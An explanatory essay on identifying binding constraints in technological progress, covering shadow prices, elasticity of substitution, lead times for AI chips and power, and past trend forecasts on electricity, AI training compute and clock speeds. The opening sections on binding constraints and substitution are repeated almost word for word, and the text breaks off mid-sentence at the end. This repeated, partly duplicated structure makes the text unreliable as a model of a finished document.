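# Identifying Which Constraint Will Limit Technological Progress

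## Binding constraints, substitution and lead times

Technological progress requires several inputs, which differ between technologies. Training an AI model, for example, takes computing chips, electricity, data and skilled people. Inputs grow at different speeds, and at any given time one of them may hold back the rest. Economists call this input the binding constraint. Increasing it would raise output most, while increasing the others would add little. Liebig's law of the minimum, from nineteenth-century agronomy, expresses a similar idea about plants, whose growth is limited by the nutrient in shortest supply relative to their needs.

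Forecasters need to know which input limits a technology now and which will limit it later. Prices, delivery queues and experiments are mostly evidence about the current constraint. Predicting the later one also requires estimating how fast each input can grow and whether people will find ways to use less of it. These concepts are much older than AI and come from the economics of factories and farms, but AI is the case with the best-measured inputs.

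### Binding constraints and shadow prices

Production in fixed proportions is the simplest case. Suppose a company sells computing from its data centres, and every unit it sells requires a set amount of chips, power and staff time, with no way to trade one for another. Its chips can support 50 units, its power supply 100 and its workers 400. Then

output = min(chips, power, workers) = min(50, 100, 400) = 50.

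Adding enough chips for one more unit raises output to 51. Adding another worker, or enough power for one more unit, leaves output unchanged. Chips are therefore the binding constraint, while power and workers are slack, meaning that some of each goes unused.

Each number is the amount an input can support, so the binding input need not be the scarcest in the everyday sense. For example, the 400 might be what twenty technicians can support, and the 50 what a hundred thousand chips can support. Technicians would be far rarer than chips, but hiring another would achieve nothing because chips are the binding constraint.

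An input's shadow price is the gain in output from one more unit of it, whatever its market price. In the data-centre example it is 1 for chips and 0 for the other two. *Duality*, a textbook chapter on optimisation by Van Roy and Mason, gives a more detailed example. A manufacturer earns $3,000 on each car and $2,500 on each truck, and four departments limit what it can build: car assembly, truck assembly, metal stamping and engine assembly. The most profitable plan, about 20,400 cars and 6,500 trucks, earns $77.3 million and uses all the stamping and engine assembly capacity. One percent more stamping capacity would add about $681,000 of profit, and one percent more engine assembly capacity about $92,000. More car or truck assembly capacity would add nothing, so both have a shadow price of zero. The car assembly line is still about 90 percent busy under this plan, so someone walking through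 the plant could easily mistake it for the bottleneck.

Two departments bind here at the same time, one much more tightly than the other, so it helps to rank constraints by their shadow prices. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) do this for whole economies in *Growth Diagnostics*, where they define the most binding constraint on a country's growth as the one whose relaxation has the largest direct effect on welfare.

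Shadow prices hold only for small changes. Van Roy and Mason show that if the manufacturer expands engine assembly far enough, truck assembly becomes the constraint instead. In their example, this happens after engine capacity grows by about a third. Extra stamping capacity is more valuable, but only up to a 5.5 percent increase. Beyond that, the car line is full and more stamping capacity is worth nothing. The size of a shadow price therefore doesn't show how much capacity can be added before the price changes, and a company that triples the capacity of its bottleneck will leave most of the new capacity idle.

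An input's price does not show whether it is binding, though people also use "expensive" as if it meant "binding". A high price may only reflect what the input costs to make, while a permit with a small fee can hold up an entire site. Hausmann and colleagues make a parallel point about policy, where the biggest barrier need not be the one that matters. If a country's problem is that few people there want to invest, lifting even a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing may do almost nothing for growth.

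A company's spending shows how much its output depends on each input only if the company can buy as much as it likes of everything at the going price. Such a company keeps buying each input until the last dollar spent on any of them brings the same gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard consequence that, if doubling every input doubles output, each input's share of the budget equals the percentage gain in output from one percent more of it. But such a company has no bottleneck in the strong sense, because those bottlenecks appear where money cannot quickly buy more of an input.

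### How easily one input replaces another

Real producers have some room to adjust. A data centre short of power can install more efficient chips, and a laboratory short of researchers can automate part of their work. The elasticity of substitution is a number for how easily one input replaces another. Formally, it is the percentage by which a cost-minimising producer shifts the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. It is zero under fixed proportions. Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are complements, needed together, and inputs with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes, which can stand in for each other. (The plain word "elasticity" refers to something else, the percentage change in an output from a one-percent change in one input.)

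Economists usually study this with the CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. For two inputs K and L with equal weights it is

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Set both inputs to 1, and output is 1. Now hold K at 1 and let L grow without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, the term with L shrinks to nothing, and output approaches (½)^(1/ρ), which is the same as 2^(σ/(1−σ)). With an elasticity of 0.5, output can at most double. With 0.2 it can rise by at most 19 percent.

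A job with two one-hour steps illustrates the doubling. If one step becomes instantaneous, the job takes one hour instead of two, so the worker can finish twice as many jobs in a day. That is the most that improving that step alone can achieve. Whenever the times or costs of two necessary steps add up, the elasticity between them is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues use this case for two parts of an AI training process, only one of which AI systems know how to improve.

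| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible output when one input becomes unlimited (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on whether AI could speed up AI research without more hardware, contains most of these ceilings. They rise steeply as the elasticity approaches 1. An elasticity of 0.7 allows a fivefold increase in output and 0.8 a sixteenfold one, so an error of 0.1 in the estimate can more than triple the answer. At exactly 1 there is no ceiling, but returns still diminish, so a hundred times as much L gives ten times the output. Above 1, the producer could drop either input and still produce something, though less.

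How quickly output approaches its ceiling as L grows depends on the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.2, doubling L raises output by 17 percent, out of a possible 19 percent. At 0.5, doubling L raises output by a third and a tenfold increase raises it by 82 percent, out of a possible 100 percent.

These figures depend on where the calculation starts. "At most double" describes a producer whose two inputs matter equally today. If the fixed input has nine-tenths of the weight, unlimited L adds only 11 percent at the same elasticity of 0.5; if it has one-tenth, output can rise up to tenfold. Jones and Tonetti (2026) leave the weights out of their illustration in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In that illustration, even infinite amounts of every other task leave output equal to that of the scarcest task, which they call a weak link.

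Forethought gives two more reasons to be cautious about the formula. Both seem right to me in general, whether or not the argument about AI holds.

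## Binding constraints, substitution and lead times

Technological progress depends on several inputs. Training an AI model, for example, takes chips, electricity, data and skilled people. These inputs grow at different speeds, and at any given time one of them may limit progress. Economists call that input the binding constraint. Increasing it would raise output most, while increasing the others would add little. Liebig's law of the minimum, a nineteenth-century principle in agronomy, is a version of the same idea. It states that the nutrient in shortest supply relative to a plant's needs limits how much the plant grows.

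Forecasting a technology requires knowing which input binds now and which will bind later. Prices, delivery queues and experiments are mostly evidence about the present. The later constraint also depends on how fast each input can grow and whether people find ways to use less of it. AI's inputs are the best measured, but these concepts are much older and come from the economics of factories and farms.

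### Binding constraints and shadow prices

Production in fixed proportions is the simplest case. Suppose a company sells computing from its data centres, and every unit it sells requires a set amount of chips, power and staff time, with no way to trade one for another. Its chips can support 50 units, its power supply 100 and its workers 400. Then

output = min(chips, power, workers) = min(50, 100, 400) = 50.

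Adding enough chips for one more unit raises output from 50 to 51, but adding enough power for one more unit, or another worker, doesn't raise it at all. Chips are therefore the binding constraint, while power and workers are slack, meaning that some of each goes unused.

The numbers measure how much each input can support, so an input can be binding without being scarce in the everyday sense. If the 400 stands for twenty technicians and the 50 for a hundred thousand chips, technicians are far rarer, but hiring another would achieve nothing because chips are the limit.

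An input's shadow price is the gain in output from one more unit of it, whatever its market price. In the data-centre example, it is 1 for chips and 0 for the other two inputs. *Duality*, a textbook chapter on optimisation by Van Roy and Mason, gives a more complex example. A manufacturer earns $3,000 on each car and $2,500 on each truck, and four departments limit what it can build: car assembly, truck assembly, metal stamping and engine assembly. Its most profitable plan is to build about 20,400 cars and 6,500 trucks, which earns $77.3 million and uses all the stamping and engine assembly capacity. One percent more stamping capacity would add about $681,000 of profit, and one percent more engine assembly capacity would add about $92,000. More car or truck assembly capacity would add nothing, so the shadow price of each is zero. But the plan keeps the car assembly line about 90 percent busy,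 and someone walking through the plant could easily mistake it for the bottleneck.

Two departments bind here at the same time, one much harder than the other, so it helps to rank constraints by their shadow prices. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) does this for whole economies, defining the most binding constraint on a country as the one whose relaxation has the largest direct effect on welfare.

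Shadow prices hold only for small changes in capacity. On Van Roy and Mason's numbers, truck assembly becomes the constraint once the manufacturer expands engine assembly by about a third. Stamping is the more valuable department to expand, but after a 5.5 percent increase the car line is full and further stamping capacity is worth nothing. The size of a shadow price therefore doesn't show how much capacity a company can add before that price changes, and a company that triples its bottleneck's capacity may leave most of the new machines idle.

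An input can be expensive without being binding, though people use "expensive" as if it meant "binding". Its high price may only reflect what it costs to make. A cheap input can also bind, as when a permit with a small fee holds up an entire site. Hausmann and colleagues make a similar point about policy, where the biggest barrier need not be the one that matters. Lifting a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing, for example, may do almost nothing for growth if the country's problem is that few people there want to invest.

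A company's spending shows how much each input affects output only if the company can buy as much as it likes of everything at the going price. It will then keep buying each input until the last dollar spent on any of them brings the same gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard result that each input's share of the budget then equals the percentage gain in output from one percent more of it, provided that doubling every input doubles output. But such a company has no bottleneck in the strong sense, because bottlenecks appear where money cannot quickly buy an input, and this company could always have bought more.

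### How easily one input replaces another

Real producers have some room to adjust. A data centre short of power can install more efficient chips, and a laboratory short of researchers can automate part of their work. The elasticity of substitution is a number for how easily one input replaces another. Formally, it is the percentage by which a cost-minimising producer shifts the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. It is zero under fixed proportions. Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are complements, needed together, and inputs with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes, which can stand in for each other. (The plain word "elasticity" usually means something else, the percentage change in an output from a one-percent change in one input.)

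Economists often study this with the CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. For two inputs K and L with equal weights it is

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Set both inputs to 1, and output is 1. Now hold K at 1 and let L grow without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, the term with L shrinks to nothing, and output approaches (½)^(1/ρ), which is the same as 2^(σ/(1−σ)). With an elasticity of 0.5, output can at most double. With 0.2 it can rise by at most 19 percent.

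A job with two steps that each take an hour illustrates the doubling. If one step becomes instantaneous, the job takes one hour instead of two, so the worker finishes twice as many jobs in a day. That is the largest gain possible from speeding up that step alone. Whenever the times or costs of two necessary steps add up, the elasticity between them is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues use this case for two algorithms that both go into training a model, where AI helps to improve only one.

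| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible output when one input becomes unlimited (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Most of these ceilings appear in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on whether AI could speed up AI research without more hardware. The ceilings rise steeply as the elasticity nears 1. An elasticity of 0.7 allows a fivefold rise and 0.8 a sixteenfold one, so an error of 0.1 in the elasticity can triple the calculated ceiling. At 1 the ceiling disappears, but returns still diminish, so a hundred times as much L gives ten times the output.

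Output also nears its ceiling much sooner when the elasticity is lower. At an elasticity of 0.2, doubling L raises output by 17 percent, out of a possible 19 percent. At 0.5, doubling L raises output by a third and a tenfold increase raises it by 82 percent, out of a possible 100 percent.

The limit depends on how much weight each input has at the start. "At most double" assumes that the two inputs matter equally today. If the fixed input has nine-tenths of the weight, unlimited L adds only 11 percent at the same elasticity of 0.5. If it has one-tenth, output can rise tenfold. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) leaves the weights out of its illustration, in which even infinite amounts of every other task leave output equal to that of the scarcest task, the weak link.

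Forethought's note gives two further warnings that apply well beyond AI. First, economists tend to estimate the elasticity from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, so applying the formula to a thousandfold change assumes that it holds far outside the tested range. Second, estimates tend to be higher over longer periods. One explanation, which Forethought takes from the economist Charles Jones, is that people need time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. A factory whose workforce suddenly doubles has too few machines at first, but ten years later it may have a different kind of production line. A scarce input can therefore limit output less in the long run than in the short run, even if its supply doesn't grow.

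### Inputs that grow at different speeds

The data-centre example can be extended over time, with chips, power and workers still needed in fixed proportions. The company starts with enough chips for 50 units, enough power for 100 and enough workers for 400. Its chip supply grows by 40 percent a year and its power supply by 15 percent, while its workforce stays the same size.

| Year | Chips | Power | Workers | Output | Binding constraint | Chip trend ÷ output |
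|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 400 | 50 | chips | 1.0 |
| 3 | 137 | 152 | 400 | 137 | chips | 1.0 |
| 5 | 269 | 201 | 400 | 201 | power | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1,446 | 405 | 400 | 400 | workers | 3.6 |
| 15 | 7,778 | 814 | 400 | 400 | workers | 19.4 |

Chips are the binding constraint for about three and a half years, then power until about year ten, then workers. A crossover date is when one input replaces another as the binding constraint. To find the first one, divide the logarithm of the ratio of power's starting level to that of chips by the difference between their logarithmic growth rates: ln(100/50) ÷ (ln 1.40 − ln 1.15) ≈ 3.5 years. This date is sensitive to the inputs. If chips grew by 30 percent a year instead of 40, or if power started at 150 instead of 100, the crossover would come more than two years later.

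A forecaster who extended the chip trend alone to year 15 would overstate output about 19-fold. This method, called single-variable extrapolation, extends the past growth of one quantity and leaves out what that growth depends on. It makes no error for the first three and a half years, but that record can't be used to predict the crossover, because slack inputs don't limit output until the slack runs out.

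The example also shows that the binding input need not be the slowest-growing one. Chips grow fastest and bind first, while the number of workers does not grow at all, yet workers do not bind for almost ten years. A teaching calculator from Stanford compares only growth rates (45 percent a year for chip production, 35 for networking, 28 for memory bandwidth and 15 for energy) and labels the slowest, energy, "binding". If proportions are fixed and the rates never change, the slowest input does eventually bind, but predicting when requires the starting levels. The calculator lists its own simplifications, including that it treats the inputs as independent even though more chips need more energy.

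If the inputs can partly substitute for one another, the handover from one binding input to the next is more gradual than in the example. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 among the three inputs and equal weights, the crossover dates stay the same, but one percent more chips raises output by 0.62 percent at the start, 0.33 percent in year five and 0.12 percent in year ten. For several years around a crossover, two inputs limit output about equally.

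The other unrealistic feature is that the company keeps buying 40 percent more chips a year long after it runs out of power for them. A real company would stop, and growth in chip purchases would slow. An observer who saw only the purchases might then conclude that chips were in short supply, when the cause was a shortage of electricity. Real companies would also invest in power, and power's 15 percent would rise after a delay that depends on lead times.

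### Stocks, flows and lead times

A stock is a quantity at one moment, such as the chips now installed in data centres, and a flow is a quantity per unit of time, such as the chips that factories deliver in a year. If a company has 100 chips running and receives 40 more each year, its stock grows by 40 percent in the first year, 29 percent in the second and 22 percent in the third. To keep the stock growing at 40 percent a year, deliveries must also grow by 40 percent a year. If deliveries doubled immediately to 80 a year, the company would have 180 chips after one year instead of 140, or 29 percent more.

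A shortage in a flow therefore slows growth, while everything already installed keeps running. One current example is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips placed beside the processor in an AI chip. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the HBM shortage to last at least until the end of 2027 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*), which limits how many AI chips companies can add to those they already have. Similarly, in the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the efficiency of AI algorithms is a stock, and researchers produce a flow of improvements to it. Improvements can continue even if the number of researchers stops growing.

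Mixing stocks and flows leads to false comparisons. The Stanford calculator compares growth rates for the yearly output of chip factories, which is a flow, the power available to data centres, which is a stock, and the memory bandwidth of each new chip generation, which is neither. The slowest-growing of these is not necessarily the constraint.

The lead time of an input is the delay between deciding to expand its supply and having more of it. Lead times in the AI supply chain run from months to more than half a decade:

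| Input | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Order of AI chips | tens of weeks |
| Data centre | 1–2 years |
| Very large data centre | 1–3 years |
| Chip factory | about 19 months in Taiwan, 38 in the United States |
| Grid cables | 2–3 years |
| Large power transformer | up to 4 years |
| Direct-current cables | more than 5 years |
| Gas turbine, reserved in mid-2026 | delivery in 2031 |

The figures for chip orders and data centres come from *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports the figures for factories, which the engineering company Exyte supplied. The cable and transformer times come from an industry survey in the IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures*. The turbine date comes from the chief executive of the manufacturer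 GE Vernova, quoted in Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026).

These lead times vary. The same kind of factory takes twice as long to build in the United States because permits take longer and construction crews do not work around the clock. Lead times can also lengthen as demand grows. Buyers wait twice as long for cables and large transformers as they did in 2021. Enough money and pressure can shorten lead times. Epoch AI notes that Elon Musk's company xAI completed Colossus, a cluster of more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days, compared with the typical one to two years.

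When lead times run in parallel, the total wait equals the longest of them. A company that orders a building and a transformer on the same day may have a finished building without power for two years. Lead times add up when one step must finish before the next can start, as with a permit and then construction.

In the three-input example, power starts to bind after three and a half years. If new power takes five years to arrive, the company needed to order it a year and a half before the example begins, when half its power was idle. If it waits until the shortage is obvious, the new power arrives eight and a half years into the example. The size of the order matters as much as the date. If the number of chips grows by 40 percent a year, it multiplies more than fivefold in five years, so equipment ordered to match today's chips will power less than a fifth of the chips the company has when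 it arrives.

### The output and the horizon

Which constraint limits AI progress depends on how progress is defined. One common measure is the training compute of the largest training run, meaning the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. The inputs to such a run are mostly physical. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* identifies power as the constraint likely to bind first, followed by chip manufacturing.

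If the output is the capability of models, the candidates for the binding constraint also include data, researchers and the compute that laboratories spend on experiments. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the compute needed to match the language model GPT-2 on its basic training measure by a factor of 700, according to the figure that Cunningham and colleagues use. Capabilities could therefore keep rising, though more slowly, if a power shortage stopped training runs from growing.

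Faster AI research does not necessarily raise economic output. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate while broad ones do not. The economy also includes tasks that AI does not perform, and these weak links may limit total output. Two analysts can therefore name different bottlenecks and both be right if one is discussing training runs and the other GDP.

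The binding constraint depends on the time horizon for two reasons. First, supply has more time to adjust over a longer horizon. Within a year or so, supply consists of what exists and what is already on order, so the binding constraint is whatever earlier buyers ordered too little of. Over ten years, companies can expand the supply of nearly any input with a five-year lead time, so the remaining concern is inputs whose supply responds weakly to spending even given time. Second, the elasticity of substitution tends to rise over time as people redesign their methods around what is plentiful.

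News of a shortage can lower short-run forecasts while raising long-run ones. The IEA projects that data centres' electricity use will roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, and it thinks shortages of chips and energy equipment have made faster growth before 2030 less likely. But it also thinks demand after 2030 could be higher than it previously expected, partly because companies are now spending heavily to end those shortages.

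## Forecasts that extended a single trend, and how they turned out

In the data-centre example, extending the chip trend fails only because another input becomes the limit. Real forecasts also fail because forecasters mismeasure the starting point, and because a trend can slow down without stopping. The forecasts below, on electricity, AI training and processor speeds, gave numbers that can be checked against later data.

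### Electricity for computers

In May 1999 *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by its columnist Peter Huber and the consultant Mark Mills. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article and the dispute it started. Huber and Mills estimated that the internet used 8 percent of US electricity and all computers and chips together 13 percent. They projected that the digital economy would use half of the grid's power within a decade. This projection extended the growth in machines and traffic. Americans were buying 36 million PCs a year, and Huber and Mills reported that web traffic was doubling every three months.

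Jonathan Koomey of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the figures against measurements. Huber and Mills had assumed that a PC with its peripherals draws 1,000 watts, but Koomey's *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (2000) put a PC and monitor at 150 to 200 watts. Measured data cut the estimate of the internet's electricity use about eightfold. All office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3 percent of US electricity, including the power used to manufacture it. Mills replied that network equipment was hidden in official statistics under "other", a category that exceeded 300 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Koomey answered that just under two-thirds of that category was an accounting correction unrelated to computers. The simplest evidence against Mills was that growth in US electricity sales slowed from 2.6 percent a year between 1985 and 1995 to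 2.1 percent a year as the internet took off.

The forecast used the wrong starting share and the wrong growth rate. Going from 13 percent to 50 percent in ten years requires the share to grow by about 14 percent a year. At that rate, the correct starting share of 3 percent would have reached only 11 or 12 percent, so the bad starting figure accounts for most of the miss. In *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, a talk from August 2026, Koomey says internet traffic actually doubled every year. Over a decade, that multiplies traffic by about a thousand, while doubling every three months multiplies it by about a trillion.

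Even a thousandfold rise in traffic need not show up on an electricity meter. Koomey's talk gives the identity that connects the two:

electricity per year = (computations per year) ÷ (computations per kilowatt-hour).

If computing grows a thousandfold and efficiency five-hundredfold, electricity use only doubles. In their own article, Huber and Mills described a new Cisco router that handled 16 times the traffic of its predecessor on the same power, and an industry roadmap for a chip with 67 times as many transistors on about twice the power. They simply asserted that demand was outrunning efficiency gains like these.

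The data centres behind the internet used about 1.5 percent of US electricity in 2006 and stayed just under 2 percent after 2010. These figures exclude PCs and networks, but there is no evidence that including them would bring the total near half. Koomey and four co-authors estimate that all computing worldwide used about 6 percent of electricity in 2024, according to the summary in Koomey (2026), *New report out today*.

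Forecasters then made the opposite mistake. US data centres' electricity use rose by almost 90 percent between 2000 and 2005, by 24 percent over the next five years and by 4 percent between 2010 and 2014. In 2016, Berkeley Lab's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* projected a further 4 percent rise by 2020, from 70 to 73 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Electricity use had stayed nearly flat while companies were moving servers from their own back rooms to large, well-run facilities. Berkeley Lab (2016) estimated the savings from efficient practices at 620 terawatt-hours over a decade, almost nine times what the industry used in a year.

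AI ended the plateau. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that electricity use rose from about 60 terawatt-hours in 2016 to 76 in 2018 and 176 in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the US total. Its figures for 2018 to 2020 are above every scenario in the 2016 report, even though it also revised the starting level down. The 2016 projection was only modestly too low by 2020, its final year, but extending its flat line to 2023 would have given less than half the estimated use.

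Part of the efficiency gain could not have continued indefinitely. The *2024 U.S. Data Center Energy Use Report* (Shehabi, 2025) notes that data centres in 2007 commonly drew two to three times the electricity their computers used, with the rest going mostly to cooling. By 2023 this overhead had fallen to 30 percent of the total, so eliminating it would save at most 30 percent. Shehabi and colleagues also found a smaller extrapolation error in their own earlier model, which had extended a yearly percentage rise in the wattage of the largest servers for so long that it described machines nobody has built.

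Koomey was right about Huber and Mills but made the opposite error as a co-author of the 2016 report, so his current view that forecasts run high needs separate support. There is some evidence for it. Developers ask several utilities about the same project, and the utilities may count each request as new demand. In his talk, Koomey quotes James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, who thinks the queues for grid connections may be overstated by a factor of three to five. Utilities' combined forecasts of five-year growth in US peak demand rose from 24 gigawatts in 2022 to 166 in 2025, according to Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025). Shehabi and colleagues note that utilities have consistently forecast too much demand in the past.

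The comparison with 1999 is weaker because growth in total US electricity use slowed during the boom that Huber and Mills described but has risen during this one, from zero between 2018 and 2023 to 2.1 percent in 2024 and 2.4 percent in 2025. Data centres account for only part of that increase. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, expect data centres to use 11.8 percent of US electricity in 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent. They base this estimate on chip shipments and state that they do not model limits on grid power. If power becomes the limit before chips do, their central figure will be too high for a reason unrelated to demand. Their estimate for 2024 was at the low end of the range that the team had published eighteen months earlier.

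### Training compute

The next forecast missed by far more than those of Huber and Mills, even though its measurements were good and theirs were bad. In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems, from the image recogniser AlexNet in 2012 to the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. The compute used in the largest runs had grown 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months, or increasing roughly tenfold a year. Before 2012, it had doubled about every two years.

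OpenAI said this trend might last because new AI chips were on the way and the biggest runs used hardware that cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. It also warned that cost and chip physics would eventually end the trend, and that past trends could not show when. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, went further and told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to continue for five years on proven hardware.

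AlphaGo Zero took 1,860 petaflop/s-days to train. One such unit is a day's work for a computer that performs 10^15 operations a second, so the total is 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Extending this over the nine years from October 2017 to October 2026 gives

1.6 × 10^23 × 2^(108/3.4) ≈ 6 × 10^32 FLOP.

Training the largest models of 2026 took somewhere between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, about a million times less than the trend gives when extended from AlphaGo Zero. But AlphaGo Zero was a record, about fifty times above the fitted trend. Extending the fitted trend itself gives about 10^31 operations, ten thousand to a hundred thousand times more than those models took.

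Training compute kept growing very fast, doubling every nine to twelve months from AlphaGo Zero to the largest models of 2026. But the forecast's doubling time was too short by a factor of about three, which compounded over nine years into an overestimate by a factor of a million. Brockman's version was also clearly too high. Five years at the old rate would have multiplied compute by 200,000, while nine years of actual growth multiplied it by at most 6,000.

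Within two months, Ryan Carey pointed out in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) that compute was growing tenfold a year while the price of a computation fell tenfold only every four to twelve years, so spending had to rise to make up the difference. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and calculated that the cost of a record run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (The formula has a small error; subtracting the two growth rates gives 1.05 to 1.3 years.) A company with a research budget of $20 billion could then keep up with the trend for about 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could keep up for five or six years if it spent 1 percent of GDP, about the Manhattan Project's peak share, on a single run. Hardware a thousand times cheaper than expected would add another three or four years, which gives Carey's limit of 3.5 to 10 years.

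Carey offered these as upper bounds, and the trend broke well before any of them. A LessWrong post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled less than once in the three years after OpenAI's analysis, compared with about ten times in the three years before it. The largest known run was then GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which used only about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero. A run that stayed on trend would have used about a hundred times as much compute as GPT-3 and cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion. The trend rested on few data points, as a dispute in the post's comments shows. One reader objected that AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, had used enough compute to keep the trend roughly on track. The author thought this figure came from a misreading of how DeepMind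 had trained AlphaStar, and the two estimates differed more than tenfold.

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), published in January 2022 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was the fullest critique. Lohn and Musser estimated the cost of continuing the trend at Google's rates for renting chips. The largest training run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, more than a year of the Apollo programme by October 2024 and more than US GDP by June 2026. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not already, and that future progress would depend much more on better algorithms and skilled researchers than on huge increases in compute.

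Lohn and Musser were right about the trend but only half right about what followed. Better algorithms did matter, as the 700-fold saving on GPT-2 shows, but the compute used in the largest runs also grew by a factor of hundreds or thousands after GPT-3. They thought that data traffic between processors was arguably the main obstacle to bigger models, and they cited experts who doubted that developers could spread training across many more processors. Their example of a very large system had 4,480 chips, but xAI later built Colossus with more than 100,000. Calculating when a trend will become unaffordable shows where it has to stop, but gives little idea of how fast companies will increase compute after they fall below the trend.

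### Processor speeds and national energy use

The Semiconductor Industry Association roadmap that Huber and Mills quoted was also a forecast, and it did rather well. It projected that the leading chip would go from 21 million transistors at 400 megahertz to 1.4 billion at 1,800 megahertz in "a decade or so". Chips with that many transistors were on sale by 2008. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, rose much faster than projected and then slowed sharply. Desktop processors passed 1,800 megahertz in 2001 and reached 3,800 in 2004. Extending the growth from the roadmap's 400 megahertz in 1999 to 3,800 in 2004 would have given a forecast of about 36,000 megahertz for 2009. Desktop chips were still below 4,000 that year, and the fastest today peak at around 6,000.

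Clock speeds stalled because Dennard scaling ended. Under this rule, engineers who shrank a transistor could also lower its voltage, so a chip with more and faster transistors ran no hotter than the old one. By the mid-2000s they could not lower the voltage much further without transistors leaking current when switched off. Faster clocks then meant more heat than a computer could remove. Manufacturers kept adding transistors, but used them to put several processors on each chip. The roadmap had tracked transistors, speed and power together, which may be why it projected much lower clock speeds than the recent trend implied.

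An older error was the once common belief that energy use and GDP had to rise together, so that a country which used less energy would produce less. Koomey dates the failure of this idea to the mid-1980s and attributes it to substitution: given enough time, businesses can replace much of the energy they use with better equipment or information. A forecaster who treated the historical ratio of energy use to GDP as fixed was assuming an elasticity of substitution of zero.

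### What the forecasts left out

These failures have four main causes, and some forecasts combine several of them.

Forecasts that omit efficiency gains overestimate resource use, as Huber and Mills's did. The 2016 plateau shows that adding an efficiency trend does not fully correct a forecast, because that trend has its own limits and may be offsetting growth that later speeds up.

A second cause is a ceiling, either on budgets, as with AI training, or in physics, as with clock speeds. Budget ceilings are the easiest to find in advance, and when a trend is fast, the date it reaches the ceiling hardly depends on the assumptions. Lohn and Musser projected that a record training run would first cost more than US GDP in June 2026 if compute per dollar stayed constant, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two years. They also calculated that by the end of 2025 a single run would need every AI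 chip in every data centre for three years. A tenfold error in their chip count would move that date by one year.

Substitution causes a different kind of error, in which a forecaster correctly sees that an input has slowed down but wrongly infers that the output will too. Clock speeds stalled, but software that could use several processors at once kept getting faster. The energy case is similar.

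The last cause is treating an input as the output. Huber and Mills used machines and traffic as a stand-in for electricity, and many readers of *AI and Compute* used training compute as a stand-in for progress in AI. Training compute in 2026 is a million times below the extended trend, but AI capabilities have clearly not fallen short by that much. One reason is that developers came to need less compute for the same result. Lohn and Musser note that by 2018 developers could match AlexNet with a twenty-fifth of the original computation.

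The size of a miss also depends on whether it is measured in quantity or in time. Carey used the trend to estimate when the largest training runs would use as much compute as simulating a human brain through eighteen years of childhood. The median estimate of that compute was about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which the trend would have passed by early 2022. The largest runs of 2026 are close to that amount. The forecast was therefore wrong by a factor of a million in quantity but by about five years in the date of this milestone, which is tolerable for some purposes.

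### Why trend forecasts often work

A list of famous failures is a biased sample, since nobody writes rebuttals of trends that continued. A fair test takes many technologies, hides the later data and scores the forecasts. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies. They used a generalised form of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In their version the cost of any technology changes by a roughly constant percentage each year, at a rate that differs between technologies:

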